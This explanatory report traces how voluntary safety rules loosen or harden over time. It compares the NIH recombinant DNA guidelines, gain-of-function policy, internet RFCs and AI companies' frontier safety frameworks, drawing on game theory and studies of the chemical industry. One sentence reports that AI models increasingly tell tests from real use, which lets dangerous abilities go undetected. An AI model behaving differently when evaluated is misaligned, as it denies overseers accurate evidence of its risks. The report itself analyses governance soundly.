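# How Voluntary Safety Rules Change as an Industry Matures: Recombinant DNA, Gain-of-Function Research, Internet Protocols and AI Company Frameworks

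## What it means for a voluntary safety rule to drift

A voluntary safety guideline is a technical safety rule that a scientific field, a company or a standards body adopts without a law requiring it. Such rules are common in young technologies, where the people doing the work usually see its dangers before legislators do. *World Standards Day* (2024), an article on a website about industry self-regulation, calls industry standards "soft law", meaning rules that no court will enforce but that still shape what companies do.

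The same safety rule can be mandatory for some laboratories and voluntary for others. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, makes its rules on genetic engineering a condition of its grants. A private company that takes no NIH money need not follow them unless a state or city has made them law.

A voluntary safety rule drifts when its requirements change over time or when people start to follow it more or less closely. Few of the rules in this report keep their original form. A rule loosens when it covers fewer cases, applies later, uses weaker wording or carries a milder consequence. It hardens when the opposite happens or when it gains an enforcer.

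An invented clause makes this concrete. Suppose a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) promises: "We will test every model before release." A model here is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced commitments of this kind through successive versions of AI companies' safety policies and named six dimensions on which a change counts as material. Applied to the clause, they look like this:

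| Dimension | A looser version | A harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "every model more capable than our last" | "every model and every major update" |
| Threshold or trigger | "within 30 days of release" | "before our own staff use it" |
| Actor | "the team that built it will test" | "an outside laboratory will test" |
| Strength of obligation | "we may test" | "we must test" |
| Disclosure | none possible | "and publish the results" |
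| Consequence | none possible | "and withhold any model that fails" |

The clause does not require disclosure or specify a consequence, so later drafts can only make it stricter on those two points. A company can test a model, find it dangerous and release it anyway without breaking the promise.

Deciding whether a change loosens or hardens a rule takes some judgement. If a new version requires tests on more models but allows them to happen later, Zhu's rule is to count the change as a weakening and flag it as mixed, though another reader might classify it differently. Zhu also counts it as a weakening when a commitment moves out of the main policy into a companion document, which Zhu calls relocation. Zhu treats dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" as a material change, because the list fixed what the company had to cover, whereas dropping one from a list that begins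 with "for example" leaves the rule intact, because those items only illustrate it.

### Four ways a rule can change

A voluntary safety rule drifts most plainly when the company revises its text, as in the table. This is the best documented kind of drift because anyone who has both versions can compare them.

Practice can also weaken while the text stays the same. For example, a company may still promise to test every model before release but give testers four days instead of the three weeks they once had, or it may offer a model to the public as a "preview" and not count that as a release. Comparing documents cannot reveal these changes, so detecting them requires dates, logs, audits or measurements of conduct. A company may also do more than it promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that a company might strengthen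 its internal process while simplifying the public document, or do the opposite.

Sometimes a rule drifts because the technology changes, even though nobody edits or disobeys the rule. Requiring tests before release made sense when the danger began at release. But if a company's own engineers use a powerful model for months before customers see it, the rule allows those months of use without testing. The company can also learn less from the same test than it used to. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

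Finally, an outside body can take over the rule, as when a funder makes it a condition of funding or a legislature writes it into law. California has partly done this. Its law on frontier AI, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. Takeover usually hardens a rule because someone can now enforce it. But a legislature may set a lower standard than the most careful company had kept, and a statute is slow to amend when the science changes.

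### Four fields and their first rules

Recombinant DNA research joins DNA from different species and puts the result into a host cell, most often a bacterium. Scientists in the field first reported the technique in 1972 and were also the first to warn about it. They feared that a bacterium carrying a toxin gene, a piece of a tumour virus or a new resistance to antibiotics might escape and spread. After a meeting in California, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out provisional rules and asked individual scientists to follow them until national bodies had written their own. In 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that were stricter than the recommendations they replaced, according to the abstract of the government notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The NIH could use its grants to enforce the guidelines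 on the researchers it funded, but not on industry.

Those guidelines are based on containment levels, which are sets of laboratory precautions that are stricter for experiments thought to be more dangerous. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, Talbot's official history from 1983, describes four physical levels.

- P1 is an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory.
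- P2 adds safety cabinets for certain operations.
- P3 draws air inward through the whole room, so that nothing drifts out.
- P4 confines all work to airtight cabinets, which scientists reach into through glove ports.

The guidelines also use a biological scale, EK1 to EK3, for how poorly the host bacterium and the DNA it carries would survive outside the laboratory. EK1 is a standard laboratory strain. EK2 is a weakened strain, for which laboratory tests must show that the inserted DNA survives in natural conditions at a rate below one in 100 million. Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that for EK3, researchers must confirm that result in animals and other relevant environments. The guidelines assign every permitted experiment using this bacterium both a P level and an EK level, so a later revision can relax either one.

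Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is routine, and the dispute is about experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily, kill more often or evade immunity. Influenza researchers wrote the first rule for themselves in 2012, when they paused experiments on making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. Critics mainly feared an accidental escape, but also that someone might deliberately copy the work. Here too, the government enforces the rules through its funding. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes the White House policy of summer 2026, which bars federal money for seven kinds of experiment and hands review to an independent board. Violators lose their funds and face up to five years without new federal life-science grants. The policy does not cover privately funded work unless Congress passes a law.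 Stricter rules can still be vague, and according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the policy's vagueness will complicate the rules.

The internet's rules come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body of engineers that anyone can join and that decides by rough consensus. It publishes its standards as RFCs ("Request for Comments"), a numbered series that began in 1969. Many RFCs, though not all, are standards, and they give words such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY fixed meanings so that readers can tell requirements from advice. A published RFC is not reworded. Engineers change a rule by issuing a new RFC and marking the old one as updated or obsolete. Early RFCs dealt mostly with incompatible machines and network congestion, and eavesdropping and forgery became central concerns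 later. The IETF cannot punish a manufacturer that ignores an RFC, and the manufacturer breaks no law. However, its equipment may fail to connect with everyone else's, and a large browser maker or network operator can refuse connections that don't meet the standard.

Frontier safety frameworks, the newest of the four, are AI companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risk from their most capable models. They have names such as Responsible Scaling Policy or Preparedness Framework. The first appeared in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish one. Bengio and colleagues found that most frameworks concentrate on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on advanced cyberattacks, and on models that act autonomously in dangerous ways.

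A framework typically sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. These promises are if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, then the company will tighten its security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. In OpenAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarised it, a model at the "High" threshold requires security controls and safeguards, and at "Critical" further development must stop until specified safeguards are in place. The company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed them. Outside audits have no common standard, and the laws that affect these frameworks are recent.

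### Why loosening can be right

People who write a safety rule before they know how large the danger is have to allow for that uncertainty. Berg and colleagues wrote that protection "should be greater at the beginning" and that later experience would move the danger ratings "upward or downward". On this view, a rule that never relaxes is as suspect as one that relaxes at once. If the danger proves small, keeping the original precautions wastes money and delays useful work, and it may teach laboratory staff that safety rules are a formality.

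Whether a safety rule should keep requiring a test depends on the test's expected benefit and its cost. Let *p* be the chance that a model would cause a given harm, *H* the size of the harm, *r* the share of such cases that the test would catch and prevent, and *c* the cost of the test. Testing is worthwhile for society while *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *c*. Suppose the harm is $1 billion, the chance is one in a thousand, and the test would prevent half of such cases. The test then saves $500,000 on average, so if it costs $200,000, the rule should keep requiring it. If research shows that the chance is one in 100,000, the average saving falls to $5,000 and the rule should drop it.

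That is an evidence-led change, in which new knowledge alters the estimate of the risk or of how well a safeguard works. If the risk stays the same but a rival's launch date makes each week of delay more expensive, so that the test costs $600,000, the calculation again favors skipping the test. This is a pressure-led change, which people make because of cost, competition, politics or publicity while the risk estimate stays the same. It may be rational for the company, but the danger is as large as before, and much of it falls on people who save nothing when the company skips the test. Pressure can also make a rule stricter, as when a scandal forces new precautions on work that is no riskier than before.

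Competition also produces an argument that falls between the two. A company may reason that if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, its own restraint prevents little harm, so *r* really has fallen. This argument has some merit, but nobody has learned anything from the rival's release about how dangerous the model is or how well the test detects that danger, so the change counts as a response to pressure. Stelling and colleagues note that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry.

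There are arguments for and against requiring strong evidence before relaxing a safety rule. The NIH's *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* proposed that containment start high and change "only if there is a substantiated change in the assessed risks". In comments on that draft, Daniel Callahan argued that nobody is morally obliged to do the research but everybody is obliged to do no harm, so the benefit of the doubt should go to those who are worried. Robert Sinsheimer added that society could stop making the pesticide DDT but could not recall an organism that multiplies by itself. If he was right that the process is irreversible, loosening needs stronger proof than hardening does, because only a mistaken hardening can be undone. The opposing worry is that nobody can prove a technique harmless, so requiring such proof would make the first draft of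 the rules permanent.

### Telling evidence from pressure

Motives are hard to see from outside, and people who relax a burdensome rule can nearly always find a scientific reason for doing so. It is easier to tell from the record whether there was new evidence, who judged it, and whether the change was announced.

Evidence counts as new if it appeared after the earlier version of the rule and bears on the danger or the safeguard. A study that the people who wrote the first rule already knew about cannot explain why they changed their minds. Years without an accident are some evidence, but weaker when few people were looking for accidents or when the rule itself may have prevented them.

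It matters who judges because the people who know most about a technology often gain most from a looser rule. They may still be right, but their finding is more credible when outsiders who have access to the data and no stake in the answer reach it too.

To judge whether a company announced a change, Zhu looks only at what the company itself publishes about the revision. A change is announced if a reader of that account would learn that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment or its general class without the direction or the substance, and silent if the account does not mention it. Some companies publish no account at all. A company can explain at length why a policy changed without listing what changed, and readers need that list to check the explanation. Stelling and colleagues also argue that without change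 logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening.

The three questions can have different answers for the same change. When the AI company Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, it published its reasons, so the change was announced, but the other two questions remain open. A silent change may still rest on sound evidence that nobody wrote up.

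### Forces that might move a rule

Six forces recur as candidate explanations for drift, and several of them can push in either direction.

- New evidence about the danger or the safeguard. Talbot credits risk experiments that the NIH paid for with part of the scientific support for its revisions.
- Cost, whether of an airtight laboratory or of the weeks that a careful test adds to a product's schedule.
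- Competition, between companies or countries, for customers, discoveries or prestige.
- Incidents, including suspected ones. Worry about laboratory escapes grew after the Covid-19 pandemic, 虎嗅网 notes, although scientists still disagree about where the virus came from.
- The threat of law. Members of the US Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none reached the floor of either chamber; a bill that fails may still change how people behave while it is pending.
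- Control of a bottleneck, something that everyone in the field needs and that one body can withhold. Research money is the clearest case, and it reaches only those who depend on it.

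## What theory and studies of other industries predict

Social scientists have several explanations for why organisations drop, keep or tighten voluntary rules. Most of the evidence comes from older industries such as chemicals, shipping and spaceflight.

### Competition and the threat of law

A game with two firms shows how competition can lead firms to drop a safety rule that both would like to keep. Each firm chooses whether to keep or drop the rule, which is costly to follow. The table lists firm A's payoff first.

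| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A drops the rule | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops the rule, A gets 1 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. Dropping the rule is better for A whatever B does, so in game theory it is A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both firms drop the rule and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it.

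Now suppose someone fines a firm 2 for dropping the rule. The firm then earns 2 by dropping it if the rival keeps it, and −1 if the rival drops it too. Keeping the rule still earns 3 and 0, so the firm does better by keeping it whatever the rival does. Any fine above 1 would be enough, because without a fine a firm gains 1 by dropping the rule, whether or not its rival keeps it. But a firm weighs the fine by its chance of getting caught. If inspectors catch only a quarter of violators, a fine of 2 costs 0.5 on average, and both firms go back to dropping the rule.

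Firms that compete year after year can sometimes sustain a shared rule without a fine. Suppose each firm keeps the rule until it sees the other drop it, and then drops it for good. A firm that drops the rule first gains 1 this year and loses 2 in every later year. Let δ be the value the firm puts on a payoff of 1 next year, measured in this year's payoffs. The later losses are then worth 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 1 whenever δ is at least one third, so a moderately patient firm keeps the rule. If the rival takes an extra year to notice, δ must be at least 0.58. Secrecy therefore makes a shared rule harder to sustain, and so does a race in which each firm thinks the next year will decide the outcome.

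This theory predicts that a firm will loosen its rule soon after a rival does, or when it expects a rival to, and that it will prefer promises that depend on what rivals do. It also predicts that rules become more binding when someone can detect and punish violations. The game's payoffs leave out harm to the public, so they are not a basis for judging whether the rule was worth keeping.

Firms may also adopt a rule to prevent legislation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, lobbying costs consumers money, so firms can forestall it with voluntary restraint. As a simplified example, suppose a pollution law would be worth $10 million to the people who live near some factories, and campaigning for it would cost them $4 million. They will campaign if the firms do nothing. If the firms voluntarily clean up enough to be worth $6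 million to the residents, the law would add only $4 million, so campaigning would no longer leave the residents better off. The firms then have no reason to clean up more. The residents are as well off as they would have been after a successful campaign, and the firms have avoided a stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone at least as well off as legislation would, once the costs of influencing policy are counted.

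Their model implies that a voluntary rule should strengthen or weaken with the political threat. If the cost of campaigning rose to $7 million, for example, the firms would need to offer only $3 million worth of clean-up. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their toxic chemical releases when the threat grew. This measure is imperfect because membership also grows when the public cares more about pollution, and concerned customers or employees can put pressure on a firm without any threat of legislation. Pollution equipment also remains after the threat has passed, whereas a company can delete a written promise the next time it revises the document.

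### How practice moves away from a rule

Both explanations so far can hold when everyone understands the danger, but even careful people can lose sight of it. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, traces how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had assumed that hot gas would never damage them. After a flight in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They calculated that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal, so they accepted the erosion as a tolerable risk. Later flights brought more damage, and the engineers judged it against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

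Vaughan's account makes it harder to tell changes justified by evidence from changes made under pressure. The engineers had data, tests and a record of safe landings, so they saw each change as justified by new knowledge. But the record covered only the conditions in which the shuttle had flown. Challenger took off in far colder weather than any earlier flight, and rubber seals work poorly in the cold.

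Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offered a more general model. People have some freedom in how they do their jobs, within limits beyond which the company goes bankrupt, the workload is more than staff will accept, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier methods, and both move the work towards the safety limit. People learn where they can save money or effort through small everyday variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules.

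The safety limit is hard to see because dangerous systems usually have several layers of protection. When somebody weakens one layer, no accident follows because the others hold. Rasmussen traced this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where different people made decisions about loading, passenger numbers, harbour design and timetables. Each was trying to save time or money, and none could see how much of the safety margin the others had already used up. Layers of protection are therefore likely to weaken together when cost pressure dominates.

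Departing from a written rule is not by itself a sign of danger. Rasmussen observed that practically nobody follows rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by "working-according-to-rules". He also doubted two common remedies, extra safety margins and safety campaigns, because people tend to use up the extra margin and campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He thought it more promising to find the limits of safe operation, make them visible to the people doing the work and let them practise near those limits. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later simulation study, reproduced the movement towards danger that he described. This supports the logic of his model, but a simulation built on his assumptions cannot show how often real organisations behave this way.

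In Rasmussen's model, people gradually leave a rule they once followed, whereas with decoupling, practice may never have matched the rule. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. To keep that legitimacy, they decouple the formal structure from the daily work and inspect the work less closely. For example, a company might appoint a safety committee and never send it an important decision. This theory predicts rules about offices, procedures and reports more often than rules about measured results. It also predicts that companies will publicise changes that make their rules stricter and say little about changes that weaken them, which fits Zhu's finding that AI companies announce loosening less often than strengthening.

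The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen focused more on the form a change takes. Their *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) describes four types, which are easy to apply to a promise to test every model before release.

- Displacement: the company deletes the promise and puts a different one in its place.
- Layering: the promise stays, and the company adds an exception or a further requirement beside it.
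- Drift: the words stay the same while circumstances change, as when employees start using models for months before release. (Mahoney and Thelen use "drift" only in this narrow sense.)
- Conversion: the words stay the same but people apply them differently, for instance by deciding that a public "preview" is not a release.

The type of change depends on whether a rule's defenders can block edits and how much room its text leaves for interpretation. If defenders can block edits, people who want change add to a precise rule and let a vague one go out of date. If nobody can block edits, they replace a precise rule and reinterpret a vague one. A company that writes its own policy can usually edit it at will, so the theory predicts that it will openly replace its precise promises and quietly reinterpret its vague ones.

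### What happened in the chemical industry

The best statistical evidence on voluntary safety rules comes from Responsible Care, a programme that the main US chemical trade association created in October 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Every member had to adopt the programme, whose six codes contained more than 100 management practices.

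King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, pointed out that the codes did not specify a level of pollution. They required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could in principle satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress each year, their chief executives signed the result, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

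To see whether the programme worked, King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions that factories must report to the US government, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and calculated the expected emissions for a facility of a given size and line of business. They then measured how far each facility was above or below that figure and how the gap changed from year to year.

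The companies that joined were larger and better known than those that didn't, and they polluted more than others in the same line of business. Large, well-known firms have more to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so some may find it worthwhile to keep a rule that others ignore, unlike the identical firms in the game above. Firms that polluted more may have wanted help, or a way to hide a poor record. King and Lenox suggest that membership could act as a "smoke screen", since outsiders could no longer easily tell careful companies from careless ones.

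Members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. The difference was 0.045 points a year, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.4 in firms' yearly changes. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a method that relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that the programme did not speed up its members' progress. Industry-wide toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the decade, so someone who looked only at members' falling emissions could easily have credited the programme.

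Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that firms choose whether to join. The programme will look less effective than it is if firms that find pollution hard to cut are more likely to join, and more effective if the joiners tend to be firms that would have cut pollution anyway. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001 and used instrumental variables to address this self-selection. An instrumental variable here is something that makes a firm more likely to join but does not itself affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too, but that pressure would not directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions.

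With this method, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline. The estimate depends on the assumption that cleaner methods do not spread between plants within a firm. It also seems sensitive to how the analysis is done. In an earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, they found no average change in pollution relative to plant size, and increases of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. They did not find an average reduction in pollution from the programme in either the draft or the later paper.

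The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), got a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large.

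A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas the neighbours bear much of the harm from routine emissions. Companies that share safety methods therefore have good reason to use what they learn about explosions. If this is right, a voluntary rule works best where a company that broke it would itself be harmed. The wider literature is just as divided. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list some studies that find voluntary pollution programmes effective and others that find them useless or harmful.

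### When voluntary rules have an enforcer

Responsible Care later became stricter. The industry told its critics that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of the later programme, reports that Responsible Care required independent certification of every participant in 2005. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King cites a federal report that credited his research with Lenox for directly helping to improve Responsible Care. Published measurements of a weak rule can therefore help make it stricter, though they were probably not the only cause here, since the security programme came soon after the attacks of September 2001.

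The US nuclear power industry had an enforcer much earlier. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, its companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants, and the sociologist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox attribute the contrast with the chemical industry to the small number of nuclear companies, the limited competition between them and the government regulator in the background. The institute twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In terms of the two-firm game, nuclear companies had less to gain from dropping the rule and faced a credible penalty if they did.

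Enforcement can also backfire when it takes the form of an explicit threat. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. As the pre-emption model would suggest, facilities under threat may make a promise only to make the threat go away. Facilities with poor compliance records, which most needed to improve, were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

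### The problem of disasters that have not happened

These studies are a weak guide to catastrophic risk because they depend on events that happen often. King and Lenox measured emissions partly because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a single firm, and the study that did measure accidents had thousands of plants to compare. Suppose ten companies each have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe every year. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe within ten years is about 1%. If they all weaken their rules and this triples the risk, the chance is about 3%. In either case, almost certainly no catastrophe will occur in those ten years, so nobody could tell from the record whether the weaker rules were safe.

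The accident results may not carry over either. A chemical company pays for much of the damage from a fire at its own plant, but a catastrophe could do far more damage than any company could pay for, and a company has less reason to prevent the damage beyond that point. Vaughan and Rasmussen studied disasters, but they started from organisations that had already suffered one. Their studies would therefore miss any organisations that relaxed their rules in the same way and were right to do so.

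The statistical studies also do not measure what happens when a company revises a safety rule, because they compare members of a programme with non-members and do not follow changes in the text of its rules. They rely on emissions reports that the government required from every large plant, and King and Lenox warn that similar research would be almost impossible in many other industries.

The theories' predictions can still be compared with the record of revisions. The last row of the table adds the alternative to all of them, that the rules change in response to evidence.

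| Explanation | A rule loosens when | A rule hardens when |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | a rival drops its rule or seems about to | someone can detect and punish violations |
| Pre-emption of law | legislation becomes less likely | legislation becomes more likely |
| Normalization of deviance and movement towards the safety limit | small departures cause no visible harm; practice changes before the text | an accident or near miss reveals the limit |
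| Decoupling | outsiders cannot see the daily work; the text may stay strict | outsiders measure results and publish them |
| Mahoney and Thelen's types | opponents of the rule can edit it, or can reinterpret vague wording | supporters can block edits and add requirements |
| New evidence | research lowers the estimate of the risk | research raises the estimate of the risk |

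## Recombinant DNA: fifty years of revisions to the containment rules

Biologists have been revising their safety rules for recombinant DNA since 1974. The NIH published the arguments along with the rules, and according to Talbot, its record of letters, hearings and drafts filled seven volumes by the end of 1982. Anyone can therefore check what the early versions required, and often why the NIH changed them.

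### From a moratorium to a rulebook

In July 1973, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards of recombinant DNA. The Academy formed a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg, which published an open letter a year later. In the letter, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), the committee asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily put off certain experiments until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. It also asked them to think carefully before joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA. Finally, it proposed that the NIH appoint a committee to study the risks and write guidelines, and that scientists from many countries meet early the next year.

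Nobody could enforce this moratorium, but the letter stated that it could end once scientists understood the danger better or had better containment. In February 1975, 150 people, including 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and four lawyers, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They relied on containment, agreeing that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the supposed danger, and that a few were too dangerous to attempt. Their main new idea was biological containment, the use of host bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. They still knew very little about the danger. The NIH conceded in 1976 that confidence in its guidelines rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

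The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after Asilomar. Ten months later, the members laid three drafts side by side and voted on them item by item. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they had succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure".

Fredrickson could have issued the guidelines without consulting the public, but he held an open hearing in February 1976. Afterwards the NIH changed some of the "shoulds" to "shalls" and added administrative rules. It issued the guidelines on June 23, 1976, before finishing the environmental review that federal law normally required first. The official reason was that dangerous organisms were more likely to escape while no rules applied. Fredrickson's history adds that the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the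 scientists" and that some communities were threatening to regulate or ban the research themselves. He gives no count of violations, but if he was right, within 16 months a purely voluntary rule had begun to lose its hold on the scientists who had asked for it.

### How an experiment got its containment levels

Singer explains that the NIH ruled out six kinds of experiment. Researchers could not, for example, clone the genes for powerful toxins such as botulinum, use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, or release a recombinant organism into the environment. For permitted experiments in E. coli K-12, a laboratory strain of a common gut bacterium, the NIH set a physical containment level (P1 to P4) and a biological one (EK1 to EK3).

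The pair depended mostly on where the foreign DNA came from. The committee assumed that DNA from animals closely related to humans was more dangerous, because its genes might work in the human body or it might carry viruses that infect people. These were the levels for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers cut up an organism's whole DNA and insert the unsorted pieces into bacteria:

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
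|---|---|---|
| Primates | P4, or P3 with the stricter biological level | EK2, or EK3 with P3 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that exchange genes with E. coli in nature | P1 | EK1 |

The 1976 guidelines already let a laboratory relax its precautions when it had evidence about the particular DNA it was cloning. A shotgun experiment that cloned mouse genes in K-12, for example, required P3 and EK2, meaning a room with inward airflow and a specially weakened strain. If the researchers first purified the DNA they wanted to at least 99% and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, they could drop to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once they had isolated a single clone and shown that it was free of harmful genes, they could continue at P2 and EK1.

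EK2 systems were also hard to get. By January 1977 the NIH had certified only one modified virus and one weakened strain, which could be used with either of two plasmids (small loops of DNA that carry the foreign gene). It had certified no EK3 system, so anyone doing a shotgun experiment with DNA from adult monkey tissue needed one of the few P4 laboratories.

The requirements for the mouse experiment disappeared in five years. In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and "greatly eased" those for K-12, according to an archivist's introduction to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary*. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment level again for some K-12 experiments. Many scientists who used the strain now only had to notify their institution's biosafety committee, instead of sending the NIH details of their work. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH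 Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress, estimated that about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12. In July 1981 the NIH exempted K-12 research from the guidelines. According to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), the exemption still applies, except for DNA from microbes in the two highest of four risk groups, which cause serious or lethal disease.

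### Thirty months without a revision

The NIH had promised to review its guidelines at least once a year. Fredrickson thought they clearly needed revision within six months, but they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science advanced. The NIH had no written procedure for changing them. It also had to approve every change to a project already under way, which particularly annoyed researchers. Fredrickson partly blamed the scientists, who had not wanted local committees second-guessing their experiments and so had to wait for decisions from NIH headquarters.

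He also admitted that the molecular biologists who drafted the guidelines had not consulted enough experts on infection, who would have had a better idea of how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. In June 1977 the NIH brought specialists together in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and Talbot reports that they reached a consensus that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Fredrickson described the workshop as a synthesis of "old and new information". The revision was still based on evidence, but some of that evidence was new only to the committee. The first version had been strict partly because its drafters lacked knowledge that others already had.

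Meanwhile, members of Congress were proposing much harsher rules. According to Johnson, some bills would have stopped all the research until somebody assessed the risk, and others would have required researchers and laboratories to hold licences. In February 1977 the NIH invited leading scientists to read parts of the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. Scientists and their organisations then lobbied hard against the bills, and Congress gradually lost interest.

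If voluntary rules exist to head off legislation, we would expect the NIH to have relaxed its guidelines as the threat of legislation faded. The relaxed version did come out after the bills had stalled, but the advisory committee had published its draft in September 1977, when a major Senate bill was still alive. The bills cannot explain why the committee wanted lower containment, though they may have affected how quickly the government dared to approve it.

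In May 1977 the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. Another lawsuit tried to block a planned NIH experiment with polyoma, a mouse virus, which was one of the agency's few direct tests of the danger that critics feared. In March 1978 a judge refused to block the experiment.

Local governments gave the guidelines some of the legal force that Congress had not given them. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to halt all P3 and P4 work for six months while a citizens' board studied it. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, and none of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions,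 and the council agreed. Several other towns made the guidelines compulsory, as did New York State and Maryland. The Cambridge board's verdict is useful evidence because its members had no careers or grants at stake, though they depended on experts for their information. It is not evidence for relaxing the guidelines, because the board endorsed the strict 1976 version.

### Lower containment, wider control

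The NIH held two public hearings on the draft revision and mailed a second version to more than 2,500 people, of whom 170 responded. With that version it published a "decision document" that explained each proposed change and why the agency had rejected other suggestions. It published another with the final text in December 1978. By the standard Zhu applies to AI companies, the NIH announced these changes fully.

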